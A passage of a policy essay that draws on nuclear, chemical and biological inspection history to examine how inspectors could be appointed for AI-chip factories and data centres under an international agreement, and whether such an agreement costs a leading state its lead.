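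International inspectors offer better protection for secrets, at least on paper. The IAEA may not pass what its inspectors learn to other states, apart from specific information that its governing board needs. A host can also keep sensitive design documents on its own premises and let the inspectors read them there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host's representatives sit in on interviews with staff and can object to irrelevant questions, though the inspectors may record the objection in their report. India goes further and requires escorts by law, according to its National Authority CWC.

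The major powers have less experience of being inspected in this way than the treaty texts suggest. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. They accepted compulsory inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also lets a state that suspects another of cheating request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. But a 1998 American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that would threaten national security. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so that exception is untested.

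### Iran's refusals in 2023 and 2025

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors who were experts in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, estimated in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the rules formally permitted it. Iran had used the same right in 2007, when it barred 38 inspectors after the UN imposed sanctions.

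When Iran barred IAEA inspectors in 2023, its complaint was mainly about other governments. Its foreign ministry called the decision retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* reported that the four had led a call that week for Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation later accused the inspectors themselves of having "politically oriented agendas".

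The agency's governing board took no action when it met that November (Davenport, 2023, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*). The remaining staff continued inspections, and that month the agency could still report that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, had grown by nearly seven kilograms to 128 kilograms.

Iran's refusal after the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. Iran closed the bombed sites to all inspectors and had not reopened them by 19 November 2026, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

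The agency no longer knows what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it last located at the bombed sites. With further enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons. *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as ruling out access until the new war that began that February is definitively over. He suspected that an inspection was really meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

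### Spying charges in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had no right to refuse individual inspectors. UNSCOM had the authority of an international body, but national governments lent it most of its inspectors and often kept paying them, so its staff had obligations to their own governments.

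UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, while Iraq obstructed its work and accused it of spying for the United States. In late 1997 Iraq expelled the American inspectors. UNSCOM withdrew most of the others too, because it would not let Iraq choose its staff by nationality. Russia negotiated the return of all the inspectors within weeks. Iraq stopped cooperating again in 1998, and in December UNSCOM left just before American and British air strikes and never returned.

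Early the next year, American newspapers reported that the spying charges were at least partly true. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. The reports didn't excuse Iraq's years of concealment, but they gave any future host country good reason to ask whether inspectors were also working for someone else.

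In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors would be employed by the UN and answerable to it. That dealt with the most obvious weakness, but Iraq still refused to admit them. They did not enter the country until November 2002, when Iraq was under threat of an American invasion.

### The end of inspections under New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country again appointed its own citizens as inspectors, from lists the other side had approved, but none were permanently stationed at factories. Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which satellites can't do.

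The system worked well for nine years. The two countries carried out 328 inspections, and both met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) confirms. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

When the United States tried to resume New START inspections in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused. It argued that Western sanctions and restrictions on visas and flights kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites. The United States denied this, and on 31 January 2023 it found Russia in breach of the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*. Three weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and called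 it absurd to expect Russia to let inspectors into such sites.

Russia promised to stay within the limits, but the United States could no longer verify this through inspections. The United States stopped sharing most of its data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Neither country had resumed inspections when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. They had already used the one extension the treaty allowed, so they would have needed a new agreement to continue.

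In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, which would not have brought back the inspectors. When the treaty expired, President Trump called for a new and better one instead. The expiry left the two largest nuclear powers without a binding limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades.

### The biological weapons protocol

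The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to create an international body that would employ inspectors. States would have declared relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some at random and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes.

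One objection was that the inspections would probably not catch anyone. A factory can grow a weapon in the same tanks it uses for vaccines, then clean them before inspectors arrive. A state also doesn't need to keep a large stock, since it can grow more from a small sample.

Mahley's other main concern was that visits would put commercial and military secrets at risk. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a visiting expert could learn a lot from the equipment alone. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits for this reason. The government wanted to protect its own research, some of it secret, on defences against biological weapons. It also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment.

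The objections that the inspections were too weak and too intrusive are compatible, because a visit can easily miss a weapons programme and still expose a company's methods. Supporters, including the European Union, replied that the draft let hosts control what visitors saw. They also thought that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. The United States wasn't persuaded, and the negotiations collapsed.

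Concern about commercial secrets had not stopped the United States from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier. The American chemical industry had helped to shape that treaty and supported its ratification. The treaty's inspectors were also more likely to find something, because a useful chemical arsenal usually means tonnes of material, so American officials could see a clearer benefit from risking secrets. Having an international body employ the inspectors did not make up for a weak test.

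### Which refusals a regime can survive

At Votkinsk in 1990, Soviet officials refused to allow the use of one machine, and in 2023 Iran refused to accept particular inspectors. Both decisions hampered inspections, but the work could continue with other inspectors and methods while governments argued. The IAEA could still measure Iran's uranium after Iran excluded a third of the specialists, but not after Iran closed the sites, regardless of how many inspectors it was willing to accept elsewhere.

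In the more lasting refusals, by Iraq, by Russia, and by Iran after June 2025, the host accused governments that wanted the inspections of attacking it or helping others to do so. Changing the inspectors doesn't answer that complaint, because the host doesn't want its enemies to get the information, whoever collects it. Some of these accusations may have been pretexts, since Iraq had a record of concealment and Iran has uranium it may want to hide. But Iraq's accusation was partly true, and a host at war has an obvious reason to hide damage to its bases.

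In 2023, Iran used its right to refuse inspectors to show its anger without breaking its agreement. Iraq had no such right, so its objection to American inspectors immediately became a confrontation with the Security Council. But a lawful refusal is hard to punish, as the IAEA board's inaction over Iran showed.

Reciprocal access helped only while both sides valued it. In 1990 the Soviet Union had its own inspectors in Utah and wanted the treaty to work, so it had good reasons to settle the dispute over the X-ray machine. In 2022 Russia gave up its access to American missile bases to keep the Americans out of its own.

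## Appointing inspectors for chip factories and data centres

At Votkinsk, inspectors could weigh and measure missiles without learning how they worked. Inspectors of AI chips may have to understand the technology they are checking, and the people who understand it best tend to work for companies and governments that would like to copy it. Many of the sites are private or military, and the most important factories are in Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state.

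The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), deals with many of these problems. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and continuously monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent. A run above 10²² operations could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre had approved it in writing. The draft is meant to halt the development of superintelligence, so its inspections are more intrusive than a certification standard would need.

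### Experts who could copy what they check

An engineer who can spot a hidden function in a chip can also remember how the rest of it works. The valuable secrets include the machine settings that keep defects rare in a factory and the training code in a data centre. Under the draft treaty, a data centre's owner would have to report all the code and data for any run above 10²² operations, and staff of a new technical body would have supervised access to them. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but they could still remember an algorithm they had seen.

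The best approach is to organise the work so that few inspectors see anything secret. The parties would already share the design of the guarantee processor, so foreign experts could study it freely. Factories could probably make it on an older production line, well away from the lines that make the most advanced AI chips.

For the AI chips themselves, inspectors mainly need to count what leaves the plant. Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips, because they have much more fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector could count them at the packaging plant, where workers join the memory to the processor, without seeing how another plant prints the circuits. Counting would not reveal a hidden function, so the parties would have to rely on the guarantee processor or on cable taps to show what the AI chip was doing.

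An agreement could also bar former inspectors from working for chip companies for a few years. That would protect companies from their competitors, but it would not stop inspectors from briefing their own governments right after an inspection.

### Where the inspectors would come from

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They also cite the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a leading model. The main chip companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. Most qualified inspectors will therefore have worked for a company under inspection or for one of its competitors.

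Government experts have a different conflict of interest. In the draft treaty, the United States and China each run their own verification effort that builds on their intelligence agencies, so an inspector from either effort is connected to intelligence work by design.

Hosts could ask nominees to list their past employers and refuse anyone with close ties to a direct competitor. Checks for links to intelligence agencies are less reliable, because a government can hide the links or recruit an inspector after the appointment. Hosts would be safer if they assumed that all inspectors will tell their governments everything they see, and limited what inspectors can see.

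Most of the posts don't require rare expertise. A person could learn fairly quickly to watch a gate, check seals and read the signed identities of chips. The parties could keep a small, separate group of specialists for the harder tests, and hosts could examine the nominees for that group more closely.

### American limits on searches

Most large data centres belong to companies, and many hold data from thousands of customers. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that government safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them. A warrant for a routine inspection is fairly easy to get, because the government only has to show that it chose the site under a reasonable general plan.

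When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required such a warrant for routine inspections that an owner resists. For a challenge inspection, it required a criminal search warrant, which needs evidence of a probable violation. The same rule would be awkward for data centres, because if China suspected an American company of cheating, it might have to give its intelligence to the US government, which would have to present it to an American judge.

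Some American businesses already have government inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that meat companies can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is there. Congress could similarly license companies to run large AI data centres only if they host foreign inspectors.

Courts might not accept that as a substitute for a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four industries with such a long history of close regulation that inspectors usually don't need a warrant, and it declined to add hotels. Data centres have a much shorter history of regulation than mines or gun dealers, two of the four, so Congress should keep a warrant procedure as a fallback.

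Export law is another obstacle. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen counts as exporting it and requires a licence. An American company could break the law by showing a chip design to a Chinese inspector in California. The US government could solve this by licensing companies in advance to show designated inspectors the documents on an agreed list.

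Customers' secrets are easier to protect if the AI chips are in a separate hall, because inspectors then have no reason to enter a room containing, for example, bank records. Under the draft treaty, states should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, though the purpose is to make the chips' use easier to verify. Data centres often mix the two today, and Scher and colleagues accept that the burden of separating them might outweigh the benefit.

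### Chinese secrecy law

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers economic development, science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. When it is unclear whether something is secret, government secrecy officials decide. An inspector could write down an ordinary fact about a data centre that officials later rule a state secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and Beijing could argue that this covers treaty inspectors.

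The agreement should therefore list exactly what inspectors may record and take home. The list could be limited to the number and identities of the chips, readings from agreed sensors, and yes-or-no test results. China would have to exempt these items from its secrecy rules before the first inspection.

Inspectors would also need immunity from prosecution, as they had under earlier treaties. But their immunity would not protect a Chinese engineer who answered their questions, so employees would need written permission to speak. Scher and colleagues would allow a researcher's home state to oversee interviews, which might reassure the host but would discourage frank answers.

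Chinese companies have their own reasons to object. A commentary from Fudan University criticises American export rules under which a project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need Washington's prior approval. Applicants would have to disclose sensitive commercial information, including the data centre's specific purpose, which the commentary calls a largely one-way transparency requirement. Mutual inspection would require both sides to disclose information, but Chinese companies would still be revealing theirs to a foreign government.

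### Military data centres

Harack and colleagues point out that armed forces relying on AI chips won't want a rival to know where all the chips are. Even an inspector who learned nothing about the computing would learn the location of a useful target.

The draft treaty would let sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. Scher and colleagues warn that this could weaken support for the treaty if other parties thought the arrangement unfair. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardware strictly while preventing anyone from locating it accurately. That might work eventually, but it would need monitoring devices that rivals trust without visiting them.

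An early agreement could instead let each state keep a fixed quota of registered chips at sites closed to foreign inspectors. At the speeds used earlier, 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so rivals could probably tolerate that many. If the agreement limited runs to 10²⁴ operations, the same chips could break it in 29 days, so the quota would have to be much smaller.

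The quota would have to apply to a state's total number of exempt chips, because the state might link several small sites. Neither limit would allow the armed forces a closed cluster of 100,000 chips, even if they insisted on one.

### Who consents in Taiwan

Inspectors normally need the host state's consent, which is hard to arrange for the chip factories in Taiwan. Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. But Beijing doesn't control the factories, so it can't open them to inspectors, and Taipei would not admit inspectors on Beijing's authority.

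Nuclear inspectors have worked around the same problem for decades. According to the NSC's *IAEA*, a web page from Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the United States first inspected the island's nuclear sites under a 1955 agreement. In 1964 the two governments signed an agreement with the IAEA that transferred inspections to the agency. Taiwan left the United Nations and the IAEA in 1971, but the inspections continued, and in 1998 Taiwan accepted the agency's stricter measures through an exchange of letters. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and has tolerated the arrangement.

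The current version is in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). It works as follows:

1. The IAEA keeps a list of the nuclear material, equipment and facilities that it will inspect.
2. The United States suspends its own right to inspect anything in Taiwan that is on the list.
3. Taiwan's government deals with the IAEA's inspectors under the agency's 1961 rules, which let a host accept or refuse each one, and gives them legal immunities.
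4. If the IAEA can no longer check an item, it removes the item from the list. The American right to inspect then revives, and the agency may tell Washington what it knows.

Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan could also declare that it considers itself bound by the treaty and will admit inspectors. Either way, Taipei would consent in practice, and Beijing would not have to recognise it as a state.

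The nuclear text would need changes. Washington could not hand over a comparable right to inspect TSMC's factories because it has none, though its export controls give it leverage to obtain one. Beijing would also object to the fourth step, which would leave the United States in charge of inspecting Taiwan's chip factories if the international body failed. The parties could instead agree to stop certifying chips from those factories until inspections resumed.

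The name would have to change too, because the nuclear agreement calls Taiwan the Republic of China. The World Trade Organization, to which both governments belong, avoids the problem by calling Taiwan a "separate customs territory".

Taipei would almost certainly refuse inspectors sent by Beijing. Taiwanese law restricts visits by mainland Chinese citizens and treats the theft of the most advanced chipmaking technology as a national-security crime. But Chinese inspectors may not need to enter the factories. Staff from other countries could count the chips at the gate, though Beijing would have to trust their count. A random share of the guarantee processors could go to a testing site in China, where Chinese experts could take them apart.

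A contract with TSMC could set out which rooms inspectors may enter, but the company can't issue visas or grant immunity, so the parties would still need an arrangement with Taiwan's government.

### Dutch machines

Aarne and Petrie would register chipmaking machines as well as chips. Random inspections would check that each machine was in its registered factory and on its registered production line. The host of an inspection is the state where the machine is located, so inspectors would not need Dutch consent to examine an ASML machine in Taiwan, though they would need it to visit ASML's own factory or examine its delivery records.

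The European Union could not easily give that consent by itself, because national security remains the responsibility of its member states. The Netherlands would probably have to sign too. This also has a nuclear precedent, since the EU states without nuclear weapons and Euratom, the European nuclear body, are all parties to one inspection agreement with the IAEA.

### A staffing example

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc keep one representative at every production site at all times. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training.

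Suppose the agreement covers 20 factories and large data centres. The parties could act separately or form three blocs, with the United States, the EU and Britain in one, China in another and Russia in the third.

| Arrangement | Host-and-inspector pairings | Inspectors for 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate parties | 20 | 500 |
| Three blocs | 6 | 300 |
| Two blocs, without Russia | 2 | 200 |

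The number of pairings matters because each pairing needs its own list of inspectors and visas, and can produce its own disputes. The staff totals include the host's representative at its own sites. If hosts didn't need a representative, and every site belonged to one of the parties, three blocs would need 200 inspectors and five parties 400.

If hosts refuse 30% of nominees, the parties have to nominate about 143 people to fill 100 places. Nominating all 143 at the start could fill every place in the first month. If the parties instead nominated 100 people and replaced those refused, with each round taking 30 days, they would need four months to fill 99 places.

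Inspectors who can work in every host country are much harder to find than inspectors who can work in one. If five hosts each independently refused 30% of nominees, only 17% would be acceptable to all five, and filling 100 places would take about 595 nominations. Keeping a separate list for each host would be easier.

The number of sites is a bigger problem than money. If an inspector cost $300,000 a year, 300 inspectors would cost $90 million a year, or less than 0.1% of the price of 20 data centres at $10 billion each. But the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and keeping inspectors from three blocs at that many sites around the clock would take 10,500 people. With its threshold of 16 chips, the draft treaty could cover many more sites than the IAEA does.

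Permanent inspectors therefore make sense only at chip factories and the largest data centres. Visiting teams could cover the rest, and the draft treaty suggests that they should be able to reach any monitored cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

### What Europe would give up, and whether Russia gets a seat

If there were three blocs, the United States, the EU and Britain would together share 100 of the 300 posts. If the United States took 60, the EU 30 and Britain 10, Britain could keep someone on duty around the clock at only two sites.

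The larger drawback is that nobody would inspect American data centres on Europe's behalf. The EU and Britain would have to rely on what the US government told them, while opening their own sites to China and Russia. The EU would also need its partners' agreement before refusing an inspector, even one who wanted to visit ASML. Britain has fewer industrial secrets at risk, but it too would have no independent check on the country with the largest AI programme.

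In return for joining the bloc, the EU and Britain could ask for reserved posts at American sites, copies of every inspection report, and the right to refuse inspectors on their own territory. If Washington denied them the reserved posts, an international inspectorate would probably serve them better.

Russia would benefit greatly from an equal share, because it would have 100 inspectors even though few of the important sites are on its territory. If one of the 20 sites were Russian, Russia would open that site and gain access to the other 19. European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officials as suspected spies after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so they would probably refuse many of Russia's nominees.

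Neither of the main plans gives Russia an equal place. Plan A would make it an observer with almost no vote. In the draft treaty, the United States and China are the only founding members of the governing council, though they could admit others. But Russia is unlikely to accept inspectors if it can't send any. A reasonable compromise would give Russia a seat in a wider assembly and let it inspect as many foreign sites as it opened to inspectors at home.

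### Alternatives to national inspectors

Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, American and Chinese auditors would visit each other's licensed data centres to check that the monitoring equipment was in place and nobody had tampered with it. Other auditors, in the chip factories, would confirm that new chips went only to those data centres. Because these auditors would mostly be checking equipment, they would need less expertise and see fewer secrets than inspectors who read training code. A government that refused the other's auditors would risk losing its own access, but this would deter it only if it still valued that access.

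An international secretariat could employ the inspectors instead. Article VII of an earlier version of the draft treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave continuous monitoring to an international agency. In the later version, a technical body coordinates the work, but American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs, and both governments verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues wanted to give each government enough assurance while limiting its autonomy as little as possible.

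The later version weakens the main advantage of a secretariat, which can protect secrets only if it is allowed to withhold them from its members. The technical body in that version has to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, so a Chinese company's secrets would reach the US government even if a neutral employee collected them. The draft also requires inspectors on challenge inspections to report only what is relevant to the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the technical body must pass on everything.

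Inspectors from neutral countries would be useful on mixed teams. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, both have chip industries and good relations with the United States and China. But they could supply only a limited number of experts, and a small country might find it hard to resist pressure from either power. Neutral inspectors would be most useful as witnesses when American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about what they had seen.

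Limits on refusals would help any of these arrangements. If a host could refuse no more than 30% of names without giving reasons, 143 nominations would guarantee 100 inspectors. Silence would count as acceptance, and a reserve list would speed up replacements.

Keeping inspectors out should also carry an automatic penalty. Under the draft treaty, chips have to stay switched off if the technical body can't verify their use, much as an American slaughterhouse has to stop when no inspector is present. The rule needs an exception for when a government withdraws its own inspectors. Otherwise, either government could shut down its rival's data centres by calling its inspectors home.

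The draft is weakest on challenge inspections. Every member of the governing council has to approve one, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. The host also has to approve the team. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

Sealed sensors can do much of the routine work of inspection. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could begin at once by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left the building.

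A host might suspect that a camera contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors might suspect that the host had rigged it. The inspectors could supply ten identical cameras and let the host choose one to install. Both sides would then dismantle the other nine. If one of the ten were rigged, they would have a 90% chance of taking it apart.

Software could replace inspectors where the secrets are most valuable. Harack argues that all parties can read every byte of a program and confirm that it keeps only the information its job requires, which nobody can confirm about a human inspector. The program could examine training code and report only whether the code followed the rules.

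The parties could not read everything, however. Harack notes that an owner who knows the test questions in advance can prepare a model to pass them, and that some questions may contain dangerous knowledge. The parties could publish the program but keep the questions secret. They would still need people to confirm that the approved program was running on hardware they trusted.

A first agreement would be most workable with resident representatives at factory gates and packaging plants, and with sensors and occasional visits at data centres. A small secretariat could employ the specialists and have the right to withhold secrets. Software could take over the most sensitive checks as the parties came to trust the hardware.

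### Signs that appointments are failing

Vacancies would be an early warning of gaps in coverage. Five inspectors can staff a post around the clock with a little time to spare, but four working 40 hours each leave it uncovered for eight hours a week, even if none of them takes a holiday. The parties should therefore report how many posts have fewer than five inspectors, because the total number of inspectors could look sufficient even when some posts are short-staffed.

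An average refusal rate can also mislead. Suppose a state nominates 143 people, including 20 specialists in chip imaging, and the host refuses 12 of the specialists and 31 of the others. The overall rate is still 30%, but a host refusing people at random would refuse that many specialists only about once in 200 times. The secretariat should track refusals by speciality and by nationality.

A host can weaken inspections by delaying them, without formally refusing. The draft treaty gives a host 24 hours to open a suspected site. A host that always took the full 24 hours, or whose cameras kept failing at the same data centre, would deserve closer attention. So would slow visas, especially if they affected only one country's inspectors.

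Retaliation is more serious. If one government refuses ten nominees and its rival refuses ten the following week, the refusals probably have little to do with the people nominated. A government that finds its own designs in a rival's products may go further and withdraw its acceptance of every inspector from that country. The agreement should provide for a quick joint investigation of suspected leaks before a government takes that step.

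A long period without challenge inspections could mean that nobody suspects cheating, or that nobody expects a request to succeed. Each party could request one practice inspection a year, which would expose an uncooperative host before anyone needed a real inspection.

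## Testing the claim that no state loses its lead

A government may turn down an agreement that makes it safer if the agreement helps a rival more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. Better chips and inspectors don't remove it, because they show whether each side is complying but not which side benefits more.

### When a rival gains more

Joseph Grieco set out the argument in his 1988 article *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. On his account, a state judges a deal roughly like this:

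satisfaction = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

The factor *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. It is larger when the rival is hostile and could turn its gain into military power. Suppose a certification agreement is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. Washington's satisfaction is 4 − 2*k*, so it refuses if *k* is above 2, even though the agreement would leave it better off.

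Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the problem is worst between two states and shrinks quickly as more join, because each rival's advantage then matters less. If the European Union, Britain and Russia also gain 4 each, and Washington compares itself with the average of the other four parties, the gap falls from 2 to 0.5 and Washington refuses only if *k* is above 8. But those three have so little AI compute that Washington would mostly compare itself with Beijing, so adding them would help less than Snidal's argument implies.

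Robert Powell, writing the same year, thought that states worry about a gap only because a rival could use its advantage to attack them. If war would do the attacker too much harm, other states can ignore the gap. Nuclear weapons have long made war between the great powers extremely destructive for both sides. On Powell's account, then, a lead in AI should matter mainly if AI could weaken nuclear deterrence.

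Aarne and Petrie worry that a lead in AI could keep growing until other states had no practical way to catch up, and that the resulting technology could undermine both nuclear and conventional deterrents. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because some officials believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. A government that believes this will treat even a small relative loss as dangerous.

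### When inspection reveals too much

In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a different reason for failed agreements: the transparency-security tradeoff described earlier. If inspectors need more access than a state can safely give, the states can't reach an agreement, even when both would like to save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

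Suppose State B will rely on an agreement only if inspections have at least a 60% chance of catching a breach. Suppose also that each ten percentage points of that chance requires inspections that reveal secrets worth half a month of State A's lead. Reaching 60% would then shorten A's lead by three months. If A would give up no more than two months for the agreement, no level of inspection satisfies both states.

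A device that reveals half as much for the same chance of detection would cut A's loss of lead time to a month and a half, and A could sign. This is the best argument for certified chips that report only a yes or a no. Such chips don't help much in the early years, when auditors would have to read logs to check a limit on training.

### A lead measured in months

One way to measure A's lead is to ask how long ago A had as much compute as B has now. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it multiplies by 5^(*t*/12) in *t* months. Setting that equal to the ratio of A's compute to B's gives

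lead in months = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(5).

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew between fourfold and fivefold a year. The table uses fivefold growth and starts with 10 units of compute for A and 3 for B.

| Change | Effective compute of A and B | Ratio | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 and 3 | 3.33 | 9.0 months |
| Certification slows both by 5% | 9.5 and 2.85 | 3.33 | 9.0 months |
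| It slows A by 10% and B by 5% | 9 and 2.85 | 3.16 | 8.6 months |
| Leaked methods double B's efficiency | 10 and 6 | 1.67 | 3.8 months |
| Each state may use at most 4 units | 4 and 3 | 1.33 | 2.1 months |

The claim that no state loses ground holds in the second row, where the burden is equal, nothing leaks and no limit binds. Even an unequal burden shortens state A's lead by less than two weeks. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that Plan A's monitoring hardware would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. If only state A paid the 1%, and bought 1% fewer chips as a result, its lead would shrink by about two days.

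Leaks and limits shorten A's lead much more. A leak that doubles B's efficiency shortens it by about five months whatever the starting ratio, and A would have to lose half its compute for the same effect. A leading state should therefore accept noticeably slower chips if they protect its methods better.

The starting lead is close to reported estimates. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan put China's best models several months or more behind. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* puts openly released Chinese models three to six months behind and cites a broader Epoch AI estimate of closer to seven months. By the formula, a seven-month lead implies a ratio of about 2.6 to one.

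Chip production alone would suggest a much longer lead. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That ratio of 25 to one would mean a lead of two years. But it compares one year's output rather than each country's whole stock, and Chinese laboratories also use American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Anthropic adds that they copy American models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

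### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers compute and efficiency but leaves out skilled researchers, data, electricity, money and hidden chips. It also treats a cap on total compute as fixing everything a state could do with AI, although that would also depend on the quality of the state's algorithms and how it uses its models.

It also assumes the ratio of A's compute to B's stays the same. Anthropic expects the ratio to grow, because a lab with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use its models to build their successors. If A's compute grew fivefold in a year and B's only fourfold, the ratio would rise from 3.3 to 4.2 and the lead from 9 to 10.6 months.

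A general slowdown lengthens the time B needs to reach A's present level. Suppose an agreement cuts both states' growth in compute from fivefold to twofold a year. The ratio between them is still 10 to 3, but B now needs almost 21 months. If the agreement freezes compute altogether, B never reaches that level, so a rule that treats both states identically can make a temporary lead permanent.

A lead in models also does not translate directly into power. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless militarily and puts more weight on how quickly armed forces adopt the technology. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that a government could field a new capability for targeting or finding software flaws in weeks. That is more plausible for a cyberattack, which needs little new equipment, than for a fleet of drones. If the Cipher Brief is right about most weapons, the United States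 could give up several months of lead with little loss of military power.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that could reassure a rival state that fears being left behind. A *balance-of-power guarantee* keeps the major states roughly equal in power, while a *sovereignty guarantee* lets a leader move ahead but bars it from threatening the others' security.

States could keep level in several ways, all of them imperfect:

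| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cap inputs, such as operations per training run | Better algorithms achieve more with the same inputs |
| Cap each state's total data-centre compute | Models and algorithms can still differ in quality |
| Cap what models can do in tests | The tests would have to withstand deliberate cheating |
| Share leading models | Chips can't easily enforce it without a trusted third party |
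| Let each bloc disable much of the others' compute | A dispute could shut down data centres |
| Move all frontier work into one joint project | It is a very large political concession |
| Hold armed forces near their present size | AI might add power without new equipment |

In Aarne and Petrie's version of sharing, another state could run the model privately on its own certified chips, perhaps for a market price, but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The developer could not later withdraw access. The follower could use the technology without gaining the leader's knowledge of how to build it.

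A sovereignty guarantee could be a promise not to develop anything that would defeat other states' nuclear weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set a precedent by restricting American and Soviet missile defences. But the United States left that treaty in 2002, so Russia and China would have reason to ask how long a new promise would last.

Missile defences are a known technology, but ruling out unforeseen ways of disarming a rival might eventually require inspectors to monitor a state's entire research system. The leading state could also promise not to deploy threatening non-nuclear weapons, and this promise would protect states that have no nuclear arms. Aarne and Petrie imagine using certified chips to prove that a drone's AI would refuse to take part in an attack, though they count this among their most speculative ideas.

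Leaders prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it lets them keep most of the benefits of being ahead. Followers have a reason to insist on balance early. If they let the leader advance on condition that it builds no threatening technology, they may be far poorer and weaker, with less to bargain with, by the time someone invents a threat that the agreement didn't foresee.

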